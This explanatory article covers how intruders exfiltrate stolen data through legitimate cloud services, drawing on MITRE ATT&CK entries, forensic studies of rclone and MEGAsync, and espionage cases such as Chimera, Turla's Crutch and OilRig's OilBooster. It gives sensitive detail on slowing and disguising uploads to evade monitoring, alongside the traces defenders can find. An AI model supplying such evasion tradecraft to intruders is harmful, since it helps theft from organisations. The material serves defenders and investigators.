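# Exfiltration of stolen data through legitimate cloud storage and web services

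## What is exfiltration through a legitimate web service?

Exfiltration means moving stolen data out of a victim's systems to a place the thief controls. That place can be an ordinary account at Dropbox, Google Drive, OneDrive or MEGA. In a composite example, an engineering firm keeps its drawings in Dropbox, so its computers exchange files with Dropbox's servers all day. An intruder gains control of one employee's laptop, opens a separate Dropbox account under a false name, and copies a folder of drawings from the laptop into it. The firm's network logs record this as another encrypted upload to Dropbox. That evening the intruder signs in to the account from another country and downloads the folder.

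The intruder broke into the laptop and then used Dropbox as any paying customer would, so the theft didn't require a flaw in Dropbox. "Legitimate" describes the service, which is a real business with many honest users and isn't run by the thief or the victim.

### What the firm's network can see

An intruder who has taken over a machine inside a network usually needs a channel for sending orders to the malware on it and receiving replies. This channel is called command and control. Stolen files may leave over the same channel or a separate one. Either way, the victim's network carries egress, meaning traffic that leaves the organisation, because malware normally opens the connection from inside.

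Organisations filter outbound traffic with firewalls and web proxies. A firewall sits at the edge of the network and allows or blocks connections according to an administrator's rules, often based on numerical addresses. A web proxy receives a laptop's request for a page and either fetches the page or refuses because the administrator has blocked that domain.

The rules come in two forms. A blocklist forbids the destinations on it and permits all others, while an allowlist permits only the destinations on it. Older documents call these a "blacklist" and a "whitelist". A network rule that refuses every outbound connection not expressly approved is called default-deny egress. Traffic to a destination that nobody at the firm has considered passes under a blocklist and stops under an allowlist. In the example, the firm has chosen to allow Dropbox, so neither list stops the upload.

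TLS also encrypts most web traffic, hiding its contents from the network in between. A proxy that does not decrypt the traffic can usually still log the server's name, the time and the volume of data, but it cannot log which account received the upload or what the files contained.

A tenant is one customer's separate area within a shared cloud service. The engineering firm's tenant and the intruder's account use the same web addresses, so only the account used to sign in distinguishes them.

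### The alternative: a server the intruder runs

An intruder can instead send the files to their own machine. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over C2 Channel* (2017) describes the usual method, in which the malware encodes the stolen data into the channel it uses to receive commands. This saves effort because the channel already exists. MITRE lists about 210 groups, campaigns and pieces of software that have done this or can do it.

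The weakness is the destination address, because the laptop in the example would be sending a large folder to a server that nobody at the firm has a reason to contact. Once one victim or security company identifies that server, every organisation that hears the warning can add it to a blocklist without losing access to anything it uses.

A cloud storage account is harder to block than a thief's own server, because blocking the provider also cuts off its legitimate users. The account also gives the thief fast, reliable storage without a server to maintain, and the thief can collect the files later without connecting to the victim again. But the provider can close the account, keeps sign-in records and answers court orders. These risks may matter little to a thief who needs the account only for an afternoon.

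### How MITRE classifies the method

Most security reports describe these thefts using terms from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE began in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a "technique" as a way of reaching a goal, a "sub-technique" as a more specific version of it, and "procedure examples" as its uses in real intrusions. Three entries under the goal of exfiltration are relevant here.

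MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020) defines technique T1567 as using an existing, legitimate external web service to carry data out instead of the intruder's primary command and control channel. MITRE adds that these services provide cover because machines on the network probably connect to them already, that firewall rules may already permit the traffic, and that TLS encryption protects it. The examples include the messaging service Telegram, the customer database company Salesforce and, in one campaign, Anthropic's AI model Claude. MITRE divides the technique into four sub-techniques by destination: code repositories such as GitHub, cloud storage, sites for sharing text snippets, and webhooks, which are web addresses that accept automatic messages from other programs.

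The cloud storage sub-technique, T1567.002, is the main subject here. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service: Exfiltration to Cloud Storage* (2020) covers services that let a customer store, edit and retrieve data on a remote server over the internet. The engineering firm's loss is an example, because files went from a laptop, across the firm's network, to a storage provider.

T1537, MITRE's *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019), instead covers data moved from the victim's cloud environment to another account on the same service. If the intruder had signed in to the firm's own Dropbox and shared the folder with the false account, the copy would have moved between accounts inside Dropbox, and the firm's firewall and proxy would have recorded no upload. MITRE notes that a defender who watches for large transfers out of the cloud may miss a transfer within it. It also mentions intruders who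 backed up a victim's cloud machines and moved the backups to their own accounts. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that works with the catalogue, cites the July 2018 US indictment of officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, for that example.

MITRE does not apply these boundaries very strictly. Two of the three procedure examples under T1537 are uploads to MEGA with no indication that the victims kept their data there, so they would fit better under T1567.002. The general T1567 page includes two entries for the Russian group APT28's use of Google Drive, although Google Drive is cloud storage. Cloud storage and command and control also overlap, because some malware receives commands through a Dropbox or OneDrive account and uploads stolen files to the same account. MITRE lists at least four such cases (Crutch, ODAgent, OilBooster and the group ZIRCONIUM)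 under both headings. Counts of these entries are therefore likely to include some cases twice and omit others.

### HAMMERTOSS, an early state case

*HAMMERTOSS*, a July 2015 report by the American security company FireEye, described malware of the same name that split its traffic among several public services. FireEye attributed the malware to APT29, a group it suspected the Russian government of sponsoring. It based this suspicion on the group's choice of targets and data, its apparent pauses on Russian holidays, and its working hours, which matched Moscow time. FireEye thought APT29 probably kept the malware in reserve in case a victim found the group's two main backdoors.

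The malware worked in five steps:

1. Each day it computed a new Twitter account name and looked for that account. The operators knew the formula and registered the name only on days when they had orders to give.
2. If the account existed, the malware read a tweet containing a web address and part of a decryption key.
3. It fetched an image from the address, in FireEye's example a page on GitHub.
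4. It decrypted data that the operators had appended to the image file. These held commands and, in some cases, the login for a cloud storage account.
5. It carried out the commands, which in several cases meant uploading information from the victim's network to that account.

The operators could then collect the results whenever they liked. They typically set the malware to communicate only on weekdays or after a chosen date, so that its traffic would blend in with that of people at work.

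Commands and stolen data took separate routes, and neither required a server belonging to APT29. In FireEye's worked example, the stolen data was only a list of the programs running on the victim's machine. FireEye did not name the storage provider.

FireEye noted that none of HAMMERTOSS's individual tactics was new and cited three earlier cases of malware that took instructions from Twitter, with references going back to August 2009. It cited no earlier case of malware uploading stolen data to cloud storage. Its report therefore gives a date by which a capable, probably state-backed group was using this method, but does not establish who used it first.

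### Who appears in the catalogue

After MITRE's revision of 12 May 2026, the cloud storage page listed 44 procedure examples: 25 groups, 16 pieces of software and 3 campaigns. MITRE released a new version of the full catalogue in October. The table sorts the examples by the service MITRE names and by type of actor. Some examples name several services, so the rows add up to more than 44.

| Service | Entries | State-linked | Criminal | General tool or unclear |
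|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropbox | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| OneDrive | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| MEGA | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Google Drive | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Amazon S3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wasabi | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Five others, once each | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No service named | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| **All entries** | **44** | **32** | **8** | **4** |

The actor columns are approximate because MITRE does not label its entries this way, so the sorting relies on public attributions. Two of the four entries in the last column, Empire and rclone, are tools anyone can use. Empire is a kit for controlling machines after a break-in, and rclone is a free program for copying files to cloud storage. The other two entries are hard to classify. Cinnamon Tempest is a China-based group that deploys ransomware, but the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Groups : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* reports MITRE's view that its motive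 may be espionage or the theft of intellectual property. For the Tsundere Botnet, MITRE cites an article on connections between Iranian intelligence and cybercrime.

This table lists four times as many spies as criminals, and the two groups seem to prefer different providers. MEGA appears in every criminal entry that specifies a service, and Dropbox and OneDrive appear in none. There are only eight criminal entries, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

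The four-to-one ratio is even less reliable as a measure of how often each technique is used, because ATT&CK is a catalogue of known cases. MITRE builds it mainly from published reports, and MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings* warns that using it as raw data on prevalence can mislead. One bias the paper describes is towards novelty, since security companies write up a new technique, or a new actor using an old one, and pass over routine cases. They will publish a report on a spy agency's custom program that uses Dropbox, but often not on another ransomware crew uploading to MEGA with a free tool. Even if somebody does publish the ransomware case, a group that does the same thing to a hundred victims still gets one entry. MITRE also notes that some companies publish far more than others, and that some kinds of victim are more likely to report.

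Five of the nine entries in the OneDrive row, for example, come from two articles. Three are from a June 2022 Microsoft article about attacks on Israeli organisations, and two are from a December 2023 article about the group OilRig.

Incident response figures come closer to measuring frequency. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins for clients, gives a percentage for each ATT&CK technique in its 2025 data. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) lists exfiltration over the command channel at 7.8%, exfiltration over any web service at 5.8% and exfiltration to cloud storage at 2.9%. The command channel therefore leads cloud storage by less than three to one, compared with nearly five to one in MITRE's lists. The gap may be even smaller, because Mandiant didn't specify the kind of web service for much of the 5.8%, and some of that could be cloud storage.

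These figures cover only one firm's clients and probably understate every exfiltration route. Mandiant puts data staging, the gathering of files in one place before removal, at 39.6%, far above all its exfiltration techniques combined. Some of those intruders may never have got the files out. In other cases, investigators presumably found the staged files but could not establish how they were taken out.

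## How does stolen data get into a cloud storage account?

A transfer to cloud storage can leave records on the victim's machine, on the victim's network and with the provider. The victim can examine the first two but usually needs the provider's help or a court order to see the third. This probably helps explain why investigators often find the files an intruder gathered without learning how the intruder sent them out.

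At the engineering firm, the intruder controls an employee's laptop and wants to copy the drawings to a Dropbox account. Each step of the transfer leaves different records.

### Opening an account and connecting a program

The intruder can open an account under a false name or use one stolen from somebody else. This normally happens outside the firm's network, so the firm has no record of it. The provider has the email address and IP address used to sign up, along with any payment details, but for a stolen account these belong to another victim.

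A program that uploads files to Dropbox normally uses an access token, a digital credential that lets it use the account without the password. The account holder signs in on the provider's website and approves the program, and the provider then issues the token. Access tokens often expire within hours, so the provider may also issue a refresh token, which the program exchanges for new access tokens. The account holder can sign in and approve the program on a different computer from the one that runs it, so an investigator who finds no visit to Dropbox's sign-in page on a laptop can't rule out an upload from it.

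The program on the laptop still needs the credential, and may keep it in a file. In *Legitimate exfiltration tools*, Ndong (2023) tested what five copying programs left behind on a Windows machine. One of them, the free program rclone, saved a settings file when Ndong set it up interactively. The file contained the provider's name and an access token, plus a refresh token for Google Drive.

For MEGA, rclone instead stores an email address and a disguised password in its configuration file. *Detecting Rclone* (Greetham, 2021) reproduces one such file, which the security company NCC Group recovered after an intrusion and which had an Outlook.com address as the user name. Such a file may remain after the intruder leaves, and it gives investigators an account to ask the provider about.

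### Choosing the files

Some intruders take whatever they can reach. In the cases Greetham described, intruders got onto file servers, browsed the shared drives and used rclone to copy a whole drive or folder. Internal file servers with unfiltered internet access were common targets.

Others are more selective. Elastic's *Potential Data Exfiltration via Rclone*, guidance from a company that makes security software, advises investigators to look for filters on the type, age and size of files. These can show whether the intruder wanted documents, design drawings or archives. At the engineering firm, a filter might select only drawings changed in the past two years.

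The intruder's filter for selecting files runs on the victim's machine, so neither the network logs nor the provider's records include it. If the firm logs the full command that starts each program, that log will contain the filter. The firm can then apply it to the same folder to estimate what the intruder took, provided the files haven't changed much. Without such logging, the filter may be lost when the program closes. Ndong found no record of rclone's commands under Windows' default settings.

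### Uploading in pieces

The program then sends the files through the provider's API, the interface through which software uses the service. A small drawing can go in a single request. For large files, many services accept the contents in pieces, so that a dropped connection doesn't force the program to start again. Google Cloud's *Resumable uploads* describes how this works in the storage that Google rents to businesses:

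1. The program asks to upload a file, and the service replies with a web address for that upload.
2. The program sends the contents to this address in one or more requests.
3. If the connection fails, the program asks how much has arrived and continues from there. With 50,000 bytes of a 100,000-byte file already stored, it sends only the second half.
4. Once everything has arrived, the file appears in the account.

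The program has a week to finish the upload. Anyone who has the upload address can send data to that upload without signing in, so a machine can complete it without holding the account's login, which leaves investigators less to find.

A file appears in the account only once its upload finishes. If the firm disconnects the laptop halfway through the upload of a large archive and the intruder can't resume within the week, the intruder doesn't get that archive but still has any files that finished uploading earlier.

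The firm's network logs may show the destination, timing and volume of the upload. In NCC Group's cases, Greetham reported lookups of MEGA's file storage addresses, and uploads that often ran for several hours.

The choice of upload program makes little difference to how the network traffic looks. Cisco Talos' *Everyday tools, extraordinary crimes* compared built-in Windows and Linux commands, third-party copying tools and cloud companies' own programs. Most produced encrypted web traffic on the usual ports, and a long, steady upload resembled a routine backup.

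The provider can record the account, the sending address, and the size and time of each file. Google Cloud dates a file from the end of its upload, which may be days after the theft began if the transfer was slow or interrupted.

### Collecting the files

The intruder can now sign in from anywhere and download the drawings. They can also run the provider's program on another computer to download new files automatically. In cases involving the Conti ransomware, Greetham saw strong indications that the thieves used MEGA's desktop program, MEGAsync, to copy stolen data from MEGA to another location.

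Many services let the account holder create a sharing link that anyone can open without an account. Rclone's *Overview of cloud storage systems* lists this feature for Dropbox, Google Drive, OneDrive and MEGA. Some services can copy files within their own servers, so the data need not pass through the thief's computer.

The thief's download from the cloud account does not involve the victim's machine or network, so only the provider can tell whether anyone downloaded the files, when, and from which address. The victim may prevent the loss by getting the account closed before the thief downloads the files, but needs the provider's records to know whether this succeeded.

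### What different programs leave behind

The machine's record varies far more than the network's. The table lists what an investigator may find, assuming the intruder hasn't deleted it.

| Program | Examples | Possible evidence on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Chrome, Edge | Browsing history, cached pages |
| Provider's own software | MEGAsync | Database of files in the account |
| General tool that keeps a log | GoodSync, FreeFileSync | Time and destination of each file |
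| General tool without a default log | rclone | Account settings and token, but no list of files |
| Malware with a storage API built in | Crutch, ODAgent | The malware itself, perhaps with a credential |

An intruder can upload stolen files through the browser already on the machine by signing in to a cloud storage account and selecting them. Packt's *Investigating cloud service client application abuse for data exfiltration*, part of a handbook on ransomware, mentions browsers among the built-in tools that ransomware crews may use. A browser is better suited to uploading one archive than thousands of separate files. In Google Cloud's web console, for instance, refreshing the page cancels the upload. Browsers also leave traces, and *Forensic Acquisition of Cloud Drives* (2016) cites research on Google Drive that recovered browser records along with the desktop program's logs and databases.

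Intruders can upload stolen data with the storage provider's own software. MEGA offers MEGAsync, which keeps folders synchronised, and MEGAcmd, which does similar work through typed commands. *Transferring leverage in a ransomware attack* (Schoenfeld and Didier) reported intruders using both. Synchronising programs have to track what is in the account, which can expose the intruder.

In June 2024 the security company NVISO responded to an intrusion that it describes in *MEGAsync Forensics and Intrusion Attribution* (2024). MEGAsync's logs showed no theft, but they might have been incomplete, so NVISO's analysts also read the program's local database. They found none of the client's data there. They did find data stolen from other organisations listed, because the database covered everything in the thief's account, including files that had never been on that machine. NVISO found those organisations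 on the leak site of the ransomware operation LockBit and attributed the intrusion to one of its affiliates. MEGAsync had stored readable file names on the victim's computer, even though MEGA's encryption prevents the company itself from reading customers' files.

Similar evidence can catch an insider. *Digital Forensic Investigation of Cloud Storage Services* (2017) describes an investigator who searched a suspect's computer, including the space left by deleted files, but didn't find the leaked design document. However, Dropbox's settings listed five recently used files with random names. After obtaining a warrant, the investigator accessed the suspect's Dropbox storage without the password and found an identical copy of the document under another name. Dropbox may have changed how its software stores such records since then, so the method may no longer work.

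Microsoft's AzCopy and Amazon's AWS CLI are command-line programs for moving data into storage rented from those companies. Administrators use them for backups and for installing software. Cisco Talos pointed out that an upload to a thief's storage may use the same program and the same shared web addresses as this routine work.

Ndong tested general copying tools with their default settings and without Sysmon, an optional Microsoft logging program, because that is how responders usually find a victim's machines. GoodSync recorded the time, source, destination and size of every file, and FreeFileSync kept a similar report. Rclone and Megatools, a set of free programs for MEGA, left no list of files, although Windows kept signs that someone had run them. Whether a victim can list the stolen files can therefore depend on which tool the thief used.

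**Malware can include code that uploads files through a storage service's API.** The intruder then needs no separate copying program. Crutch and ODAgent, which MITRE also lists under command and control, work this way. The malware needs a credential, which its author can include in the code or its operators can send later, as with HAMMERTOSS. An analyst who recovers the credential can identify the account to the provider. If many copies of the malware share one account, closing it cuts them all off.

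### Why thieves use rclone

The Rclone project describes its program as a tool for backing up, restoring and mirroring files, and for moving them between providers. Rclone works with more than 70 storage products, and several Linux distributions include it in their official repositories. Finding it on a server is therefore weak evidence of data theft unless the owner knows that nobody there uses it.

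Rclone, a free program, is very common in data thefts. The security company ReliaQuest found it in 57% of the incidents it studied. The May 2026 revision of MITRE's *Rclone* (2022) lists nine groups that have used the program, including ransomware crews and state-linked groups such as MuddyWater and Ember Bear. So even spies who have custom malware sometimes use it.

An administrator moving a company's archive and a thief copying it have much the same needs:

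- **Parallel work.** Rclone can upload several files at once, which saves time when a folder holds thousands of small ones. It can also send pieces of one large file at the same time if the provider accepts them. Rclone lists this ability for Amazon S3, Azure Blob and Backblaze B2, but not for Dropbox, Google Drive, OneDrive or MEGA. For a single huge archive, rented object storage may therefore be faster than a consumer account.
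- **Splitting.** Some providers limit the size of a file, and rclone can cut a large one into smaller files and rejoin them on download. An administrator uses this for disk images and a thief for a stolen database.
- **Filtering.** A backup job can skip temporary files, while a thief can take only drawings.
- **Speed limits.** Rclone's *Usage* includes a timetable that slows transfers during working hours so that they don't saturate the office connection. A slow transfer also helps a thief, because employees are less likely to complain about the network and an alarm based on volume may not go off. Cisco Talos found a recurring pattern of small transfers over long periods, but also ransomware cases in which the intruders took large amounts without trying to hide the volume.
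- **Recovery and checking.** Rclone can restart after the last file that arrived intact, and it compares checksums, short values computed from a file's contents, to detect damage. A thief needs this on an unreliable connection as much as an administrator does.

Rclone also makes it easy to change the destination. If the firm blocks MEGA, the intruder can edit a few settings and send the files to another provider or to a rented server. Greetham had already noted a move towards rented servers in 2021. Finding rclone therefore doesn't by itself show that the data went to cloud storage, and ReliaQuest's 57% doesn't measure cloud storage theft.

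Intruders often rename the program to look like part of Windows or a backup tool. Renaming doesn't change how the program behaves, and Cisco Talos noted that a renamed tool may still create its usual files.

### How the providers differ

**Sign-up and payment.** Schoenfeld and Didier attributed MEGA's appeal to its free accounts, its encryption and its acceptance of cryptocurrency, which makes payment partly anonymous. Google is less convenient for a thief who needs a lot of space quickly, because a new business customer gets only part of its storage at purchase and the rest after a $30 payment. An extortion group can easily afford that, but the payment may leave a record. A stolen account that already has enough space avoids the problem.

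Free storage is enough for the engineering firm's current drawings, but probably not for a company's whole file server, so large thefts usually need a paid account, a stolen one or several accounts. The review site PrivacyTools lists MEGA's free plan at 20 GB, with a daily transfer limit of 5 GB. If that limit covers uploads, filling the account takes four days. Google's main business plans range from 30 GB to 5 TB per user, and Microsoft includes 1 TB with a personal or family Microsoft 365 subscription.

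**Upload limits.** Google lets each business user upload 750 GB a day to Google Drive, and copies within Drive count towards the total. Reaching the limit would take a connection of about 70 megabits per second running nonstop for 24 hours. Many office connections would be too slow to reach it.

A single large file can exceed Google's daily upload limit. Google accepts files of up to 5 TB and lets the file that crosses the limit finish uploading, then refuses further uploads for up to 24 hours. Uploading 5 TB of smaller files would take about a week under the same rule.

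Google's request limits matter even less. A program may use 325,000 "quota units" per user each minute, and creating a file takes 50, so it can create about 6,500 files a minute. At that rate, uploading 100,000 small drawings would take about 15 minutes if the connection were fast enough.

Google has announced a daily download limit of 1 TiB (about 1.1 TB) for each project, meaning an application that a developer has registered with Google. It does not enforce the limit yet. When it does, the limit could slow attackers downloading a very large amount of stolen data, but the data would already have left the victim.

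**Encryption.** Google, Microsoft and Dropbox normally hold the keys to ordinary accounts, so they can examine stored files or hand them to a court. MEGA encrypts files on the customer's device and does not hold the keys. This difference matters less because rclone can encrypt files before sending them to any provider, so a thief can also store files on Google Drive that Google cannot read.

Encryption also makes it harder to match files in a cloud account to stolen ones. Google Drive makes checksums of stored files available, and identical files have identical checksums. The engineering firm could give Google the checksums of its missing drawings, and Google could look for them in a suspect account without anyone opening a file. This fails if the thief encrypted the drawings before uploading them, and Rclone lists no checksums for MEGA.

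Even a cloud storage provider that can't read its customers' files can record sign-ins, IP addresses, file sizes and transfer times. These records may be enough to connect an account to a theft, since the firm that lost the data can compare them with the volume and timing of its outbound traffic. They are less useful for identifying the thief, who may have signed up with false details and connected through someone else's computer.

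## How have espionage groups used cloud storage?

Chimera, a group that broke into chip makers and airlines between 2017 and 2020, carried out one of the best-documented thefts of technology companies' secrets through cloud storage. The Dutch security company Fox-IT and its parent, NCC Group, described the break-ins in a January 2021 report, *Abusing cloud services to fly under the radar*. Fox-IT later deleted the report, according to TNN Support's *Hackers spent 2+ years looting secrets of chipmaker NXP before being detected*, so the public record now consists mostly of interviews, press coverage and catalogue entries based on it.

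### Chimera

Fox-IT and NCC Group came across Chimera while helping victims between October 2019 and April 2020, but at least one break-in dated back to 2017. Christo Butcher, who led threat intelligence at Fox-IT, said in SC Media's *Hackers hijacked cloud accounts of high-tech and aviation firms* that the longest the group stayed in a victim's network was three years. Investigators more often find stays of weeks or months.

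SC Media's article and MITRE's *Chimera* (2020) together give the course of an intrusion:

1. The intruders tried passwords from earlier data leaks on employees' webmail and cloud storage accounts. They also tried likely passwords across many accounts.
2. In the accounts they opened, they looked for instructions on connecting to the company's network from outside. At one victim they found such a document in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and signed in to the company's portal within an hour. That company also required a code sent by text message, so the intruders added their own phone number to the account.
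3. Inside the network they took over an administrator's account and controlled machines with Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulated attacks.
4. They copied files from shared drives, mailboxes and SharePoint to a machine inside the victim's network and compressed them with a modified version of RAR, an archiving program.
5. They sent stolen data to OneDrive accounts, and cleared logs and deleted files on the machines they had used.

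The attackers wanted intellectual property from chip companies and passenger records from airlines. Butcher said the intellectual property was generally designs for upcoming products and research that might lead to later ones. At the airlines, Fox-IT found custom programs that repeatedly read passenger records from the memory of machines such as flight booking servers. Butcher thought a government might want to know who was travelling where, and when.

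Besides OneDrive, Chimera used Cobalt Strike's command channel to send out stolen data, according to MITRE. Duo's *Attackers Eyeing Cloud Platforms* reports that the group sent small amounts through the command channel and larger collections to OneDrive as compressed archives. The group may have chosen OneDrive partly because it handles large files well. Secrecy alone doesn't explain the split, because the command channel was also partly hidden among large providers. Dark Reading reports that Chimera ran command channels on Google and Microsoft domains.

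The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in November 2023 that one of the unnamed victims was NXP, a large Dutch chip maker. The intruders had access from late 2017 to early 2020. According to NRC, as relayed by Fudzilla, they returned every few weeks to look for new material and sent it out in encrypted archives through services such as OneDrive. How much they took is unclear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) lists proprietary chip designs among the losses. But van Gerven wrote in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years* that "large amounts" of sensitive data had left and nobody had established which designs and software they included. NXP told investors that it expected no material effect on its business.

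NXP learned of the theft through another victim. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company* recounts that intruders got into the reservation systems of Transavia, a Dutch airline, in September 2019. Van Gerven reports that Fox-IT investigated and found connections coming from NXP's IP addresses. By then the group had been inside NXP for about two years.

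Butcher concluded that companies should collect detailed logs and keep them as long as they can. That would help, though NXP could not have determined from network logs which designs were in the encrypted archives.

### Was it one group?

According to Security Magazine's *Threat group abuses cloud services, targets semiconductor companies, airline industry*, Fox-IT's analysts had only moderate confidence that a single group was behind all their cases, and they did not confirm that a state was responsible. The name Chimera comes from CyCraft, a Taiwanese security company that had investigated break-ins at Taiwan's chip makers in 2018 and 2019. CyCraft's *Operation Chimera* (2020) describes thieves looking for documents, source code and software development kits. CyCraft found 15 compromised machines and 6 compromised user accounts at one company over two days in December 2019.

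CyCraft's *Threat Attribution* compares those break-ins with the ones Fox-IT reported. Of 67 techniques seen across the two sets of cases, 42 appeared in both. Both sets of intruders seemed to work in the UTC+8 time zone, which includes China and Taiwan. Three files were identical: a copy of the archiving program, a network scanner and a tool for sending data to the cloud. CyCraft gave the cloud tool the most weight because anyone could have obtained the other two. It concluded with high confidence that the same group carried out both sets of break-ins, and it linked the group to China.

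CyCraft notes that China-linked groups share tools, and if several groups had copies of the uploader, its use in both campaigns is weaker evidence that one group was responsible. The thieves who targeted the Taiwanese chip makers also used a backdoor (malware that lets an intruder return) called Winnti, which Fox-IT did not report finding. For defenders, whether one group was responsible matters less than the uploader itself. Its use against both chip makers in Taiwan and victims in Europe suggests that cloud uploads were a routine part of the intruders' work.

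### Malware with a storage API built in

Turla, an espionage group widely linked to Russia, built the upload to cloud storage into its malware. *Turla Crutch* (2020), by the Slovak security company ESET, describes a backdoor that the group used from 2015 until at least early 2020. ESET found it on several machines at the foreign ministry of a European Union country.

Until mid-2019, the Crutch malware communicated with its operators through a Dropbox account whose login was written into the program. The operators left commands in the account as ZIP files. When Crutch next connected, it downloaded the commands, carried them out, and uploaded stolen documents to the same account. A second component watched for USB drives and packed any PDF or word-processor files on them into an encrypted archive. Some copies could also fall back on GitHub or an ordinary web domain for commands. A version from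 July 2019 took no commands and uploaded files from local and removable drives using an unmodified copy of Wget, a free download program.

ESET captured some of the operators' commands. One of them packed office documents, including deleted ones still in the recycle bin, into a password-protected archive split into 30 MB parts. ESET does not give a total for the documents taken.

OilRig, a group that researchers commonly place in Iran, built two similar programs, ODAgent and OilBooster. According to ESET's *OilRig's persistent attacks using cloud service-powered downloaders*, ODAgent appeared at an Israeli manufacturer in February 2022, and OilBooster at an Israeli local government organisation between June and August that year. Both used OneDrive accounts that OilRig controlled, with a separate folder for each victim.

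Other tools first collected files in a folder on the victim's machine for OilBooster to upload. About every 43 seconds, OilBooster compressed and encrypted the folder's contents, uploaded them and deleted the local copies. This probably produced many small uploads and left few files for an investigator to find. The files containing the operators' commands and the stolen data had Word and Excel extensions but were not real Office files. According to ESET, the malware and its operators used the extensions to identify what each file was for. The extensions would not have disguised the traffic from a network monitor, because TLS hides file names in transit.

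Using one account for several victims is convenient for a small team, and other groups have done the same. MITRE reports that the BoomBox malware used a separate Dropbox folder for each victim. Symantec's *Cloud Cover* describes Onedrivetools, a backdoor found at IT services companies in the United States and Europe, which creates a OneDrive folder for each machine it infects. Sharing an account is also risky for the spies, because an analyst who extracts the login from one victim's malware may be able to see the other victims' folders, much as NVISO did with the MEGAsync database.

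OilRig had prepared for losing its account. After ten failed connections, OilBooster requested a new refresh token from an outside website, which OilRig had probably hacked. The operators could presumably use this to switch the malware to another account without breaking into the victim's network again.

### Separate uploaders

Other groups keep the upload program separate from the backdoor, the malware that controls the machine. If the provider closes the storage account, the intruders still have the backdoor and can install a new uploader or change the login.

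The North Korean group Lazarus sent stolen data to Dropbox during Operation Dream Job, a campaign whose targets included European aerospace and military companies. According to MITRE's entry, which is based on two reports from mid-2020, the group used its own build of dbxcli, an open-source command-line program for managing Dropbox accounts.

ToddyCat, another espionage group, used a Dropbox uploader. It seems to have been able to use OneDrive too, because MITRE cites the same October 2023 article for the Dropbox uploader and for Pcexter, a program that can upload files to OneDrive. Leviathan, which has targeted maritime and defence organisations, had a Dropbox uploader called LUNCHMONEY. Candid.Technology reports that a group called Firefly used a Google Drive uploader against a military organisation in Southeast Asia.

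An uploader can also collect and prepare the files it sends. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, analyzed one with four separate components. One stored addresses and passwords for shared network drives, another sorted and compressed files, skipping those on an exclusion list, and the other two handled encryption and the upload to OneDrive. Such a program can work through a company's file servers with little supervision, which may suit a group with many victims and few operators.

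### Ordinary tools and services

State groups also use the free and commercial programs from the previous section. Earth Lusca uploaded files to MEGA with MEGA's own command-line software, and Mustang Panda sent archives to Dropbox with curl, a web transfer program included with most operating systems. HAFNIUM, a Chinese group known for its attacks on Exchange mail servers in early 2021, sent data to file-sharing sites including MEGA. The Chinese group APT41 sent the data it collected to OneDrive in a campaign called APT41 DUST, which researchers described in July 2024. MITRE's entry does not name the program APT41 used.

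The security company Seqrite published a more detailed case, which it called Operation CamelClone, on 13 March 2026. The attackers had prepared ZIP files with names chosen to interest officials in four countries. One file appeared to come from Algeria's housing ministry, and another appeared to list the weapons requirements of Kuwait's air force. The other two concerned Mongolia's cooperation with China and proposals for cooperation between Algeria and Ukraine.

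Each ZIP file contained a shortcut. If the victim opened it, the shortcut fetched a script from a public file-sharing site, and the script downloaded a renamed copy of rclone. Rclone then signed in to a MEGA account and uploaded Word, PDF and text files from the victim's desktop. Rclone also took the files that keep a user signed in to Telegram, which might let the thieves read the victim's messages. The thieves did not run a server of their own at any stage.

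Seqrite found four MEGA accounts, one for each lure, all registered with an anonymous email service. Three were empty, and the fourth held about 4 KB of gibberish documents. The attackers may have moved the real files elsewhere, or the gibberish may have come from a test or a security company's decoy machine. Very few people may have opened the lures, since Seqrite found the first ZIP file on VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files for checking, and names no organisation that lost data. The campaign shows how a spy might use MEGA, but there is only weak evidence that anything of value was stolen.

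Seqrite did not attribute CamelClone to a known group, but judged from the lures and intended victims that its purpose was intelligence gathering. That inference is reasonable, though the tools don't indicate the purpose because ransomware crews use them too.

In the same month, researchers reported that the Iranian group MuddyWater had used rclone in an attack on American networks, with the storage company Wasabi as the destination. MITRE says only that the group "attempted" the transfer. It also lists DinDoor, a variant of the Tsundere Botnet, as using rclone with a Wasabi server. The two entries may describe one operation, because the article MITRE cites for MuddyWater is also about malware called DinDoor.

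The table lists the main cases. MITRE's short entries do not include volumes, so the original investigators may still have published figures for cases marked "not in MITRE".

| Group or campaign | Known or intended targets | Service | Dates | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimera | Chip makers, airlines | OneDrive | 2017–2020 | "Large amounts" at NXP |
| Turla (Crutch) | Foreign ministry in the EU | Dropbox | 2015–2020 | None given |
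| OilRig (ODAgent, OilBooster) | Israeli manufacturer, local government | OneDrive | 2022 | None given |
| Lazarus (Dream Job) | European aerospace and military firms | Dropbox | Reported 2020 | Not in MITRE |
| HAFNIUM | Users of Exchange servers | MEGA | Reported 2021 | Not in MITRE |
| ToddyCat | Not in MITRE | Dropbox | Reported 2023 | Not in MITRE |
| APT41 DUST | Not in MITRE | OneDrive | Reported 2024 | Not in MITRE |
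| CamelClone | Officials in four countries | MEGA | February–March 2026 | About 4 KB of gibberish |
| MuddyWater | American networks | Wasabi | Reported March 2026 | Attempt only |

Without figures, it is hard to judge how much damage these thefts did, and defenders cannot use these cases to work out what size of upload to look for. A few hundred documents from a foreign ministry could be very important and still take up less space than a single video.

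### Do spies use cloud storage to blend in?

Most security companies say that espionage groups use cloud storage to hide stolen data in normal network traffic. ESET gives this explanation for Crutch and for OilRig's programs, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says much the same about APT29's use of Dropbox and Google Drive. The companies inferred this from the malware, since no operator has publicly explained the choice.

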